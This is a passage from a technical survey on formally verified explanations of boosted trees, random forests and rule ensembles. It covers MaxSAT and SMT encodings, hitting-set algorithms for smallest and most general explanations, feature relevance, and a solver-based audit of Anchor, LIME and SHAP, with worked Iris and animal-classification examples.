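Petal length also has to be in every sufficient set. If it changes to 5 while the other three measurements stay the same, Setosa's score drops to −0.41527 and Virginica has the highest score, 0.16249. The instance therefore has exactly one AXp, which contains only petal length.

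For a model with hundreds of trees, adding up each tree's best leaf for the rival class gives an upper bound on the rival's score. The bound may be too high, because the best leaf in one tree may require a petal length below 3 and the best leaf in another a petal length above 4. If the predicted class still scores higher than this bound, the candidate is sufficient. Audemard and colleagues built a fast procedure on such bounds in 2023. According to Izza and colleagues, it finds a sufficient set in polynomial time but cannot guarantee that the set is minimal, and in the worst case it returns all the features. They regard it as a preprocessing step that usually saves an exact explainer a few seconds.

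### Why the sums are a problem

The trees' structure is easy to encode. The model's four thresholds for petal length divide the possible lengths into five intervals. Each leaf gets a Boolean variable that is true exactly when the input meets all the conditions on the path to that leaf.

The difficulty is comparing the scores. "Virginica scores at least as much as Setosa" is a pseudo-Boolean constraint, a linear inequality over true-or-false variables with numerical weights. If all the weights are 1, comparing scores only requires counting, and a count over 50 trees has 51 possible values. If the weights are arbitrary and each tree has eight leaves, the weights of the 50 leaves that an input reaches can add up to as many as 8⁵⁰ different sums. An encoding into clauses has to keep track of partial sums, and it needs a separate comparison for each rival class.

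In 2019, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva avoided this translation by using an SMT solver, which combines SAT solving with theories such as arithmetic over real numbers. They used the encoding to test the output of heuristic explainers. It has one real variable per tree and one implication per path. For the first Setosa tree, r₁, these are:

(petal length < 2.45) → r₁ = 0.42762

¬(petal length < 2.45) → r₁ = −0.21853

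Setosa's score is v₁ = r₁ + r₄, where r₄ stands for the second Setosa tree. The solver looks for an input that agrees with the candidate and gives another class a score of at least v₁. This encoding is compact and keeps the exact weights, but reasoning about the linear sums slows the solver down. Ignatiev and colleagues tried the same constraints with CPLEX, a commercial solver for mixed-integer programs, and found it much slower than the SMT solver Z3.

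### Maximising the rival's lead

The 2022 method moves the sum out of the constraints and into an objective. Each soft clause has a weight, and the MaxSAT solver maximises the total weight of the soft clauses it satisfies. The hard clauses describe the trees and the fixed features, and the soft clauses express the rival class's score minus the predicted class's score.

The solver takes one rival class at a time and finds its highest possible lead over the predicted class among inputs that agree with the candidate. If this lead is negative for every rival, the candidate is sufficient, so a model with K classes needs up to K − 1 optimisations per check. The check fails as soon as the solver finds a rival with a lead of zero or more, and the solver's assignment then describes a counterexample. A tie counts as a failure, so the check errs on the side of rejecting a candidate.

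For Virginica against Setosa, each pair of trees makes the same tests, so a single variable can stand for a leaf in both trees:

| Variable | Conditions | Class | Combined score | Soft clause | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | petal length < 2.45 | Setosa | 0.72284 | ¬t₁ | 0.72284 |
| t₂ | petal length ≥ 2.45 | Setosa | −0.41527 | t₂ | 0.41527 |
| t₃ | petal length < 4.75 | Virginica | −0.41645 | ¬t₃ | 0.41645 |
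| t₄ | petal length ≥ 4.75, petal width < 1.7 | Virginica | 0.16249 | t₄ | 0.16249 |
| t₅ | petal length ≥ 4.75, petal width ≥ 1.7 | Virginica | 0.72452 | t₅ | 0.72452 |

Soft clauses need positive weights. Reaching t₁ reduces Virginica's lead by 0.72284, so the encoding gives the soft clause ¬t₁ this weight and subtracts the same amount as a constant at the end. It handles t₃ the same way, and the two constants add up to 1.13929.

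With the petal length fixed at 1.4, t₁ and t₃ are true and the other variables are false. The flower satisfies none of the soft clauses, so Virginica's lead is 0 − 1.13929 = −1.13929. Versicolor's maximum lead is 0.64125 − 0.72284 = −0.08159. Both leads are negative, which confirms that {petal length} is sufficient.

Ignatiev and colleagues state in a corollary that a set that passes this test is an AXp, but the test shows only that the set is sufficient, not that it is minimal. To obtain a minimal set, their program runs the deletion algorithm, which performs a full round of optimisations each time it tries to remove a feature.

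### Making the optimisations fast enough

Explaining one prediction can take dozens of sufficiency checks, and with eleven classes each check can involve ten optimisations. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore adapted the MaxSAT solver RC2, one of only two they knew of that accepted real-valued weights.

RC2 is a core-guided MaxSAT solver. It first uses a SAT solver to try to satisfy all the soft clauses at once. If it can't, the SAT solver returns an unsatisfiable core, a group of soft clauses that cannot all be true. RC2 adds the smallest weight in the core to a running total, relaxes the formula so that one of these clauses may be false, and tries again. The first attempt that succeeds gives the optimum. For Virginica against Setosa with no features fixed, the only core is {t₄, t₅}, because a flower cannot have a petal width both below and above 1.7. RC2 adds 0.16249 to the total and can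 then satisfy everything else.

The relaxations are the main advantage over a direct encoding. Each adds variables that represent how many clauses of a core are false, so the solver encodes the large sum piece by piece, and only as much of it as it needs to answer the question.

The deletion algorithm checks the same trees repeatedly, changing only which features are fixed. The program therefore creates one solver per rival at the start and reuses it. It passes the fixed values as assumptions, which hold only for a single call, so clauses learned in one call remain valid in the next. When a check succeeds, the assumptions in the cores are enough to guarantee the prediction, so the program can drop all the other features at once. For ann-thyroid, a dataset with 21 features, the program needed an average of three sufficiency checks per explanation.

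The program also reuses cores, which saves a SAT call each time. With a petal length of 1.4, the soft clause ¬t₁ is a core on its own, and it remains one as long as the petal length stays fixed. The program records the soft clauses, assumptions and any earlier cores that each core depends on. A small auxiliary SAT solver stores these dependencies as clauses and uses propagation, without search, to find the cores that still apply.

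Real-valued weights can also lead to a long series of small solving steps. When a core contains clauses with different weights, the solver subtracts the smallest weight from each clause and has to deal with the remainders later. The usual remedy is to divide the soft clauses into groups, called strata, and start with the heaviest. However, existing rules for forming strata often fail on boosted trees because almost every weight is unique.

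The new rule goes through the weights from largest to smallest. A weight joins the current group if it is closer to the group's mean than to the mean of all the smaller weights. In the example, 0.72452 and 0.72284 form the first group. The next weight, 0.41645, is 0.307 from their mean but only 0.128 from the mean of the two smaller weights, so it starts a second group. The weight 0.41527 joins the second group, and 0.16249 forms a third.

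Finally, the solver can stop early, because a sufficiency check needs only the sign of the optimum. The five weights add up to 2.44157, and Virginica needs at least 1.13929 of that to tie with Setosa. Once the unsatisfied clauses weigh more than the difference, 1.30228, Virginica can no longer tie. With the petal length fixed at 1.4, both clauses in the first group are unsatisfied and together weigh 1.44736, so the solver can stop. With no features fixed, it can satisfy both clauses with a long, wide petal. That flower gives Virginica a lead of 1.13979, so the solver can stop with a counterexample.

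### MaxSAT against SMT

Ignatiev and colleagues compared the two approaches on 21 public datasets with 7 to 60 features and 2 to 11 classes. Each model had 50 trees per class with a depth of at most three or four. They explained up to 200 predictions per dataset on a dual-core laptop, with no time limit. The table gives the times in seconds to compute one AXp on some of the datasets.

| Dataset | Features | Classes | MaxSAT clauses | SMT average | SMT longest | MaxSAT average | MaxSAT longest |
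|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ann-thyroid | 21 | 3 | 2,780 | 0.13 | 2.78 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| biodegradation | 41 | 2 | 5,990 | 14.70 | 234.08 | 2.31 | 5.28 |
| spambase | 57 | 2 | 9,652 | 42.78 | 439.87 | 10.13 | 41.87 |
| pendigits | 16 | 10 | 60,198 | 29.45 | 125.78 | 3.99 | 5.57 |
| texture | 40 | 11 | 82,625 | 150.86 | 1,481.71 | 24.68 | 40.57 |
| vowel | 13 | 11 | 102,611 | 60.50 | 464.07 | 11.94 | 17.62 |

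MaxSAT averaged 3.2 seconds across all instances, and SMT averaged 16.7. The gap was widest in the slowest cases. SMT took almost 25 minutes for one prediction on the texture dataset, while MaxSAT never took more than 42 seconds on any dataset. The choice matters little on easy models, and SMT was faster on most of the ann-thyroid instances. Encoding size is a poor guide to solving time, since the MaxSAT formulas are far larger, with up to 102,611 clauses compared with at most 5,771 SMT assertions.

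The heuristic explainer Anchor averaged 10.2 seconds on the same predictions and does not guarantee that its explanations are correct. It was still the fastest method on about half of the instances in the spambase, texture and vowel datasets.

Izza and colleagues reprint these AXp times in 2026 and add experiments on contrastive explanations, with a limit of 300 seconds per explanation. SMT did better here than on AXps. Many checks in a search for a CXp end with a counterexample, and the solver can start the next check from the previous one. SMT was sometimes faster than MaxSAT on small two-class models, where a CXp often has just one feature. On larger models with many classes, SMT often ran out of time where MaxSAT finished. They do not report how many instances timed out.

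They also measured how much some of the techniques contribute. Reusing the same solvers between calls made MaxSAT faster on 98.6% of the instances, by a factor of 2.6 on average. A newer technique changes the order in which the program tries the rivals. One successful rival is enough to refute a candidate, and in a search for a CXp the same two or three classes tend to succeed repeatedly. Trying the most recently successful classes first, and starting from the last assignment found, cut the average time from 24.4 to 3.5 seconds on the waveform-40 dataset and from 12.7 to 4.4 seconds on karhunen. This order cannot help when a candidate is sufficient, because the program then has to rule out every rival.

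### Forests with weighted votes

The random forests in scikit-learn, a standard Python library, average the class probabilities from their trees instead of taking a majority vote. The two methods can select different classes. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and two trees give A a probability of 0.55 while a third gives B 0.9. A majority vote selects A, but averaging selects B, with a mean probability of 0.6 against 0.4 for A.

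Izza and colleagues extended the MaxSAT method to these forests by copying every tree once per class. In the copy for a given class, each leaf's weight is that class's probability, and the forest then works like a boosted-tree model. The copies have the same paths, so they can share their leaf variables. In one of their examples, a forest of three trees classifies an iris. The trees give Versicolor probabilities of 0.615, 1 and 0.904, which add up to 2.519. The totals for Setosa and Virginica are 0.307 and 0.171.

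The tests used 50 trees per class, each with a depth of three to six. MaxSAT found every AXp within a minute, and in under 30 seconds on demanding datasets such as karhunen, which has 64 features and 10 classes. SMT timed out on several instances. Izza and colleagues recommend the method for models with up to 100 trees per class and a depth of at most six. A tree of depth d can have 2ᵈ leaves, and they expect the encoding to become unmanageable with any solver at a depth of about eight to ten.

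### Rule ensembles

The method can fail on large models even below that depth. In *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles*, Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2026) write that solver-based methods often fail to scale with the number and depth of the trees. They propose training rule ensembles instead, which are easier to explain. A rule ensemble starts with a default score for each class, and each rule adds a number to the score of one class if the input meets its conditions. Any boosted-tree model can be written as one rule per path, but then the number of rules can double with each level of depth. Boomer, the program Hu and colleagues use for training, lets the user set the maximum number of rules in advance.

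Their small Iris example has six rules. Combining those with the same condition gives:

| Condition | Setosa | Versicolor | Virginica |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | −0.31356 | −0.29661 | −0.38136 |
| petal length ≤ 2.45 | +0.38446 | −0.20587 | – |
| petal length > 2.45 | −0.20329 | – | – |
| petal length > 5.05 and sepal width > 2.75 | – | −0.20348 | – |
| petal width > 1.75 | – | – | +0.65852 |

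The flower from before is again classified as Setosa, with a score of 0.07090. Hu and colleagues write that its petal length alone guarantees this prediction, but under their rules a flower with the same petal length and a petal width of 2 scores 0.27716 for Virginica, which is higher than its score for Setosa. The correct AXp is {petal length, petal width}. The error is in a worked example and does not affect the algorithm, but it shows that counterexamples are easy to miss when checking by hand, even with six rules.

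The encoding has one variable per distinct rule condition and needs no clauses to enforce that an input reaches exactly one leaf per tree. Hu and colleagues first combined it with the existing MaxSAT method, then returned to plain SAT solving and translated the comparison of scores into clauses after all. To keep this feasible, they rounded the weights to one or two decimal places and converted them to whole numbers.

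Let a, b and c stand for the second, third and fourth conditions in the table. With rounding to two decimals, Versicolor scores at least as much as Setosa when 1 − 59a + 20b − 20c ≥ 0. With one decimal, a common factor cancels and the constraint becomes −3a + b − c ≥ 0, which takes far fewer clauses. But the solver's proof applies to the rounded model, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to use that model for the predictions as well.

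On 21 tabular datasets, the rule ensembles had an average of 130 distinct rules, compared with 401 distinct paths in the boosted trees. Average test accuracy was 93.1% for the rule ensembles and 93.3% for the boosted trees. Rounding to two decimals reduced the rule ensembles' accuracy to 93.0%, and rounding to one reduced it to 92.3%. Computing an AXp took an average of 0.72 seconds for boosted trees with MaxSAT, 0.09 for rules with MaxSAT, 0.02 for rules with two decimals and 0.01 for rules with one, though few users would notice the difference for models this small.

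The harder test was MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Hu and colleagues explained each model's predictions for 100 images, with a limit of 7,200 seconds per image. The table shows the average time in seconds for the images explained within the limit, with the number of those images in brackets.

| Model | Test accuracy | MaxSAT | SAT, two decimals | SAT, one decimal | Accuracy with one decimal |
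|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trees per class, depth 6 | 95.7% | 3,025 (100) | 2,278 (68) | 39 (100) | 95.7% |
| 30 trees per class, depth 6 | 96.5% | 5,183 (87) | 4,012 (19) | 234 (100) | 96.5% |
| 100 trees per class, depth 4 | 97.0% | 4,940 (92) | 4,593 (2) | 354 (100) | 96.9% |
| 1,500 rules per class, up to 4 conditions | 95.0% | 2,268 (100) | 1,349 (96) | 13 (100) | 90.3% |
| 1,500 rules per class, up to 6 conditions | 95.6% | 4,262 (100) | 568 (100) | 26 (100) | 93.3% |
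| 2,000 rules per class, up to 5 conditions | 95.6% | 5,209 (65) | 1,398 (99) | 32 (100) | 92.5% |

With the original weights, MaxSAT takes most of an hour or longer per image, and switching from trees to rules does not consistently help. Hu and colleagues emphasise the advantage of rule ensembles with rounded weights, which is clear at two decimals. Most of the tree models then time out, while the rule ensembles finish nearly every image and keep their accuracy.

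When weights are rounded to one decimal, the case for rule ensembles is much weaker. They are the fastest models but lose two to five percentage points of accuracy, while the boosted trees lose almost none. The boosted-tree model with 20 trees per class takes 39 seconds per image at 95.7% accuracy. Only one rule ensemble is more accurate, at 95.8%, and it takes about 1,100 seconds per image even with its weights rounded to two decimals. On MNIST, rounding the weights of an ordinary boosted-tree model therefore achieves most of the speed-up without a new kind of model.

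Rounding helps only when it is coarse. For the model with 20 trees per class, keeping a second decimal place increases the number of variables from about 116,000 to 770,000, and runs on a third of the images no longer finish. Hu and colleagues identify the growing pseudo-Boolean constraints as the main bottleneck and suggest seeking more compact encodings.

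## Proving that an explanation is the smallest or the most general

The deletion algorithm guarantees that no feature can be dropped from an explanation, but the same prediction may have another explanation that is much shorter or applies to far more inputs. Suppose a bank scores income, savings and credit history from 0 to 100. Its model approves anyone who scores at least 90 on income, or at least 20 on both savings and credit history. An applicant scores 95 on income and 50 on both savings and credit history.

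{savings, credit history} is an AXp for this applicant, because the model could refuse the loan if either value were free to vary. {income} is also an AXp, and it is the smallest because it has only one feature. However, only a tenth of the income range lies at 90 or above, while scores of at least 20 on both savings and credit history cover 80% × 80% = 64% of all possible applicants. The smallest explanation is therefore not the most general, meaning the one that covers the largest share of the feature space.

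The difference in size can be arbitrarily large. *ExplAIner* (2026), a paper on a query language for explanations, describes decision trees in which an instance has exactly two AXps, one with n features and the other with p different ones. An example is the all-ones input to a model that outputs 1 when the first n features are all 1 or the last p features are all 1. The deletion algorithm drops whichever group contains the first feature it tries to remove, and returns the other group. The paper uses these trees to prove that no formula in FOIL, the query language for trees introduced earlier, defines a smallest AXp.

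### Why size is harder than minimality

To prove that no feature can be dropped from a candidate explanation, a program needs only one check per feature. To prove that no smaller explanation exists, it must also rule out sets that share no features with the candidate. With 40 features and a candidate of six, monotonicity lets the program skip sets of four or fewer, but 658,008 sets of five remain.

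Deciding whether there is a sufficient set with at most five features generally belongs to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, because checking that a given set is sufficient is itself a coNP question. Bassan and colleagues note that later work extended the hardness results for smallest explanations from neural networks to tree ensembles. They also prove that, when an explanation of a single prediction only has to hold with a given probability, no bounded approximation of the smallest size is possible in general.

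Deciding whether a small explanation exists is easier for CXps than for AXps. To show that changing at most five features can change the prediction, it is enough to give one input for which this happens, because anyone can run the model on it and count the changed features. The problem is therefore in NP, though it is still NP-hard for neural networks. The difference disappears if the explanation only has to be one from which no feature can be dropped. For random forests, Izza and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given set is a CXp is DP-complete, as it is for an AXp.

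### The implicit hitting-set algorithm

By the hitting-set duality, a smallest AXp is a smallest set of features that includes at least one from every CXp. A single tree has few enough CXps to list them all, but an ensemble may have exponentially many, so the implicit hitting-set algorithm collects only as many as it needs for the proof. Ignatiev, Previti and colleagues published the algorithm in 2015 to find the smallest minimal unsatisfiable subset of a formula. The 2026 study of tree ensembles by Izza and colleagues adapts it to explanations.

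The algorithm alternates between two solvers. A MaxSAT solver proposes a smallest set of features that hits all the CXps found so far. A second solver, which holds the encoding of the model, checks whether this set is sufficient. If it isn't, the second solver returns a counterexample, which the program reduces to a new CXp. For the loan model x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃) and the applicant (1,1,1), a run looks like this:

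| Round | CXps known | Proposal | Counterexample | CXp learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | ∅ | (0,0,1) | {1} |
| 2 | {1} | {1} | (1,0,0) | {2,3} |
| 3 | {1}, {2,3} | {1,2} | none | – |

The counterexample in the first round differs from the applicant on features 1 and 2. The program tries to restore the original values one at a time. The model still refuses the loan when feature 2 is restored, so feature 2 can stay fixed. It approves the loan when feature 1 is restored as well, so feature 1 must remain free. This leaves the CXp {1}. Without this reduction, the program would establish only that every sufficient set contains feature 1 or feature 2. The next proposal could then be {2}, which would take an extra round.

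In the third round, the MaxSAT solver could also have returned {1,3}. Either way, the second solver finds no counterexample and the algorithm stops.

The first sufficient proposal is always a smallest AXp. Every sufficient set hits all the CXps of the instance, including the ones the program has found. The proposal is a smallest set that hits the CXps found so far, so no sufficient set can have fewer features. The proposal is also an AXp, because dropping any feature would leave a set too small to be sufficient.

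The algorithm must also stop eventually, because each counterexample yields a new CXp and an instance has a finite number of CXps. A counterexample agrees with the proposal on all the proposal's features, so the CXp obtained from it contains none of those features. The proposal hits every CXp already on the list, so the new one cannot be among them.

The size of each proposal is a lower bound on the size of the smallest AXp, even if the proposal fails, so a program can stop as soon as it has an AXp of that size. If the deletion algorithm has already produced {1,3} for the applicant, the proof is complete once the MaxSAT solver finds that no single feature hits both {1} and {2,3}. A program that runs out of time can still report, for example, that its explanation has nine features and that every explanation has at least seven.

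In the worst case, the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of features. Consider a model with 21 yes-or-no features that predicts class 1 if at least 11 of them are 1, and the input with all 21 equal to 1. Every set of 11 features is both an AXp and a CXp. To rule out a set of ten features as an explanation, the program needs a CXp that contains none of them, and the only one is the set of the other 11 features. It therefore has to find all 352,716 CXps to prove that no set of ten features is enough. The deletion algorithm finds a smallest AXp of this input in 21 checks, but it doesn't prove that no smaller one exists.

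### Smallest contrastive explanations

One MaxSAT call finds a smallest CXp for the loan applicant. The hard clauses (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) and (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃) require a refusal, and the soft clauses x₁, x₂ and x₃ represent the applicant's values, of which the solver keeps as many as it can. It can satisfy both x₂ and x₃ by setting x₁ to 0, but setting x₁ to 1 would force both of them to 0. The optimum is therefore (0,1,1), which changes only x₁, so {1} is the smallest CXp.

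With more than two classes, there is one such optimisation problem for each rival class. The hard clauses require the rival to score at least as high as the predicted class, the soft clauses keep the instance's values, and the program takes the smallest result over all rivals. The separate results can also be useful, because a user may want to know how to reach a particular class. In the six-tree Iris model from the previous section, changing the petal length from 1.4 to 4 changes the prediction from Setosa to Versicolor, and changing the petal length to 5 changes the prediction to Virginica. Both problems return {petal length}.

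The hard clauses only have to compare two counts for a majority-vote forest, but they have to compare weighted sums for boosted trees. The MaxSAT encoding avoided this difficulty by moving the scores into the objective, but here the objective already counts the unchanged features. One way around this is to run the implicit hitting-set algorithm with the two kinds of explanation exchanged. The MaxSAT solver proposes features to free, and the existing sufficiency check tests whether freeing them can change the prediction. If it can't, the features that stayed fixed are sufficient. The program reduces them to an AXp, and the next proposal must free at least one feature in that AXp.

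### Intervals instead of single values

An AXp fixes each of its features at the exact value of the instance, which is very restrictive for numerical features. *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who is 1.82 m tall, weighs 90 kg and is at risk of a disease. An explanation that fixes this height and weight does not cover someone who is 1.81 m tall. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) addresses this by replacing each value in an AXp with a set of values, such as an interval. The prediction must stay the same for every input whose values lie in these sets, and enlarging any of the sets must let in an input with a different prediction.

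One AXp can have many such inflated versions. Suppose a model approves a loan if the scores for income and savings add up to at least 100, and an applicant has 70 for income and 60 for savings. Both features are necessary, so there is only one AXp, but its intervals depend on how the program widens them:

| Method | Income | Savings | Share of the feature space |
|---|---|---|---|
| widen savings first | 70 or more | 30 or more | 21% |
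| widen income first | 40 or more | 60 or more | 24% |
| maximise coverage | 50 or more | 50 or more | 25% |

None of these intervals can be widened further on its own. A program that widens one feature's interval as far as possible before moving on to the next will miss the most general explanation, whichever feature it starts with.

Izza and colleagues search directly for the most general explanation. They measure each interval as a share of the feature's range and multiply the shares of all features, counting a feature that may take any value as 1. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, which a MaxSAT solver can maximise. Each interval can also be measured by the share of the training data that falls into it. Because this version still multiplies one share per feature, the product can be far from the share of real cases covered when features are correlated, as height and weight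 are.

The search is another implicit hitting-set algorithm. Its first candidate is the whole feature space, and each counterexample forces at least one interval to shrink. Izza and colleagues illustrate it with a majority-vote forest of three trees for the Iris dataset. Two of the trees vote for Setosa whenever the petal width is below 0.75. The flower being explained has a petal width of 0.2 and gets two votes for Setosa and one for Versicolor.

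Suppose the first counterexample is the same flower with a petal width of 0.8, for which all three trees vote Versicolor. The forest tests petal width at 0.75, 1.55 and 1.65, so it treats all widths from 0.75 to 1.55 alike. The interval for petal width therefore has to end at 0.75 to exclude the counterexample. The next proposal requires a petal width below 0.75 and leaves the other features free. It passes the check, since two votes for Setosa are now certain. If petal widths range from 0 to 3, this explanation covers a quarter of the feature space.

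The intervals exclude a counterexample if at least one feature's value falls outside its interval, so a counterexample that differs on several features adds a clause with one option for each of them. Every correct explanation satisfies all of these clauses. Each proposal has the highest coverage of any candidate that satisfies the clauses so far, so the first proposal to pass the check is a most general explanation, by the same argument as for the smallest AXp.

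### How long the search for maximum coverage takes

Izza and colleagues compare three ways to generate the proposals. The simplest MaxSAT encoding has a variable for every possible interval around the instance's value, so the number of variables for a feature can grow with the square of its number of thresholds. In the Iris example, excluding the counterexample means ruling out three of the four possible intervals for petal width.

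A second MaxSAT encoding adds variables for the positions of the lower and upper bounds. The same counterexample then requires just one literal, which means that the upper bound is at most 0.75. The third method translates this encoding into an integer program and solves it with Gurobi, a commercial solver.

The tests used 12 numerical datasets with up to 21 features and five classes. For each dataset, Izza and colleagues trained a majority-vote forest and explained 25 of its predictions, with limits of 15 minutes and 4 GB of memory per prediction. The table shows some of the results. "Inflated" is the average coverage of an ordinary inflated AXp, and "maximum" is the average for a most general explanation. The last three columns give the average time in seconds for the runs that finished, with the number of timeouts in brackets.

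| Dataset | Features | Inflated | Maximum | Proposals | MaxSAT, intervals | MaxSAT, bounds | Integer program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 6 | 52.4% | 53.6% | 1.9 | 0.1 (0) | 0.2 (0) | 0.1 (0) |
| ann-thyroid | 21 | 2.6% | 8.9% | 7.3 | 23 (0) | 10 (0) | 2 (0) |
| bupa | 6 | 0.4% | 4.2% | 18.6 | 59 (2) | 39 (0) | 13 (0) |
| banknote | 4 | 11.8% | 24.1% | 8.3 | 429 (13) | 266 (1) | 21 (0) |
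| ecoli | 7 | 3.2% | 7.2% | 19.7 | 230 (10) | 170 (2) | 54 (0) |
| appendicitis | 7 | 5.3% | 18.4% | 62.7 | 282 (19) | 172 (11) | 97 (0) |
| wine-recog | 13 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 140.7 | 88 (22) | 367 (20) | 196 (0) |

Across the 300 predictions, the interval encoding timed out 68 times, the bounds encoding timed out 34 times, and the integer program never timed out. Izza and colleagues suggest that Gurobi benefits from techniques such as linear relaxation and cutting planes, while their MaxSAT solver, RC2, is designed for inherently Boolean problems. RC2 still performs the sufficiency checks, where the tree encoding suits it well.

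Maximising coverage at least doubled its average on half of the datasets. The gain for single predictions was sometimes far larger. For one ecoli prediction, a most general explanation covered 6,350 times as much of the feature space as the ordinary inflated one. On wine-recog, the explanations also became shorter, averaging 4.3 features instead of 11.2.

For boosted trees, Izza and colleagues tested only the integer program. The average time per dataset ranged from 0.18 to 84 seconds. On ann-thyroid, the average coverage rose from 1.3% to 17.8%.

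Computing an ordinary inflated AXp of a forest took less than a second on average, so the additional coverage can take much longer to obtain. The number of features is a poor guide to the running time. Explaining predictions on wine-recog, which has 13 features, took about 90 times as long as on ann-thyroid, which has 21. The worst-case number of rounds grows exponentially with both the number of features and the number of possible feature values, and most of these datasets are small. Izza and colleagues argue that the explanation with the broadest coverage is most likely to seem sensible to a user, but they measured coverage and time and did not test this claim on people.

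### Whether a feature matters at all

A user may want to know about a single feature rather than find a particular explanation. For example, a bank might want to know whether an applicant's age is relevant to a refusal, meaning that it occurs in at least one AXp. Finding one AXp without age does not settle this, because another may include it, and there can be too many AXps to list.

Checking whether a feature occurs in every AXp takes only one solver call. Marques-Silva calls such a feature AXp-necessary. The program fixes all the other features and checks whether they are sufficient. If they are, some AXp omits the feature. If they aren't, no subset of them is sufficient either, so every AXp includes the feature.

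Relevance has a more complicated form. A feature t is relevant exactly when there is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient when t is removed. Any AXp inside such a set must contain t, and conversely, an AXp that contains t is itself such a set. The program therefore has to find a set X with two properties:

- Every input that agrees with the instance on X gets the same prediction.
- Some input that agrees with the instance on X without t gets a different one.

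Because of the first condition, the question is again whether a set exists such that something holds for all inputs. The question is easy to answer for a single decision tree, because a program can list all the tree's CXps and check whether t is in any of them. For a random forest, one option is to write the question as a quantified Boolean formula, which can contain both "for all" and "there exists", and give it to a solver for such formulas.

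Abstraction refinement uses ordinary SAT calls instead. The program starts with a simplified problem, called the abstraction, that leaves out the "for all" condition. It adds parts of that condition only when a proposed solution violates it. Izza and colleagues point out that implicit hitting-set algorithms are a variant of this method, which comes from hardware and software verification.

For relevance, the simplified problem is to find a set X that contains t, together with an input that agrees with the instance on the rest of X and gets a different prediction. If X is sufficient, t is relevant. Otherwise, the program finds a counterexample and adds a clause that requires X to include at least one feature on which the counterexample differs from the instance. If no such set is left, t is irrelevant.

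Take the loan applicant (1,1,0), who has a steady income and a guarantor but no collateral, and ask whether feature 3 is relevant:

| Proposal | Counterexample | Added requirement |
|---|---|---|
| {3} | (0,1,0) | include feature 1 |
| {1,3} | (1,0,0) | include feature 2 |
| none left | – | – |

After two counterexamples, X has to contain all three features. The simplified problem then has a solution only if the model refuses some applicant who has a steady income and a guarantor, and no such applicant exists. The program has proved, without computing any AXp, that no AXp of this approval includes the absence of collateral.

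In his 2026 talk, Marques-Silva says that abstraction refinement was orders of magnitude more efficient for random forests than a direct encoding as a quantified formula. He presents the result as evidence that methods built for a specific problem are worth the effort. The talk summarises work he contributed to and gives no running times, so it does not show how large a forest the method can handle.

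Relevance is simpler again to check for the whole model than for one applicant. A feature is relevant to at least one instance exactly when two inputs that differ only on that feature get different predictions. A SAT solver can look for such a pair in a formula with two copies of the model. Bassan and colleagues call a set of features a global sufficient reason if it is sufficient for every input. It must contain every feature that is relevant to at least one instance. They observe that it often includes nearly all the features, which makes it not very informative, so it is usually more useful to ask which features are relevant to a single prediction.

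## An audit of Anchor, LIME and SHAP on boosted trees

A solver can check any candidate explanation, including one from a tool that uses no logic. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, used the SMT encoding of boosted trees to audit Anchor and LIME. On four of their five datasets, most of the explanations were not sufficient. How much this counts against the tools depends on what they are meant to guarantee.

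### What the tools promise

Anchor, developed by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, outputs a rule that lists some of the instance's feature values. It searches for a rule with high precision, meaning that nearly all sampled inputs that satisfy the rule get the same prediction as the instance. In *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, Marques-Silva quotes the developers' definition, in which the rule anchors the prediction "locally", so that "changes to the rest of the feature values of the instance do not matter". Without the word "locally", this would define a sufficient set.

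LIME, by the same three researchers, samples inputs close to the instance and fits a simple model to the original model's predictions for them. It gives each feature a weight, which is positive if the feature's value supports the prediction. The simple model is meant only to approximate the original near the instance.

SHAP, by Lundberg and Lee, also outputs weights. It bases them on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a game among its players. Here the players are the features, and the proceeds are the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction. The weights add up to this difference, a property called local accuracy. Vidal and Ferry list two other properties, consistency and missingness, and note that under suitable definitions only Shapley values have all three. Computing Shapley values exactly requires averaging over all subsets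 of the features, so SHAP often estimates them from a sample of subsets.

These promises do not imply that the features with the largest weights are sufficient. The auditors added that interpretation for LIME and SHAP, although a user who sees a short list of top features may well interpret it the same way.

### A pit viper and a toad

Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate the audit with a tiny XGBoost model that sorts animals into seven classes. It has one tree per class, and each tree makes a single test:

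| Class | Test | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | tail | −0.0547 | 0.0079 |
| Bird | feathers | 0.2853 | −0.0547 |
| Bug | six legs | 0.1842 | −0.0552 |
| Fish | fins | 0.1946 | −0.0549 |
| Invertebrate | backbone | −0.0550 | 0.1088 |
| Mammal | milk | 0.3615 | −0.0537 |
| Reptile | venomous | 0.0290 | −0.0445 |

The instance is a pit viper, which has a backbone, a tail and venom but no feathers, milk, fins or legs. Reptile is the only class with a positive score, so the model predicts reptile. Anchor explains the prediction by the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins.

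The toad in the same dataset also meets all of these conditions. But it has no tail and no venom, so the model scores amphibian at 0.0079 and reptile at −0.0445, and predicts amphibian. The explanation is therefore not sufficient. Two of its four features, hair and teeth, do not occur in the model, so they cannot have affected the prediction.

To repair such an explanation, the program runs the deletion algorithm on all the features of the instance and tries to remove Anchor's features last, which makes them more likely to stay. For the pit viper, the repaired explanation is no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. It keeps the milk and fins features from Anchor's explanation and drops hair and teeth.

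Venom is missing from the repaired explanation, even though it is the only feature that the reptile tree tests. With the other six values fixed, reptile's lowest possible score, −0.0445, is still higher than any other class's score. If the program had tried to remove the tail before venom, it would have dropped the tail and kept venom. The method does not guarantee the fewest changes to the original explanation, and finding the fewest can be much harder.

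A sufficient explanation with redundant features needs refining. Suppose a tool explains the model's classification of a bear as a mammal with two features, hair and milk. This explanation is sufficient because milk alone gives mammal a score of 0.3615, more than any other class can reach. The deletion algorithm starts from these two features rather than from the whole instance, and removes hair.

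### The verdicts

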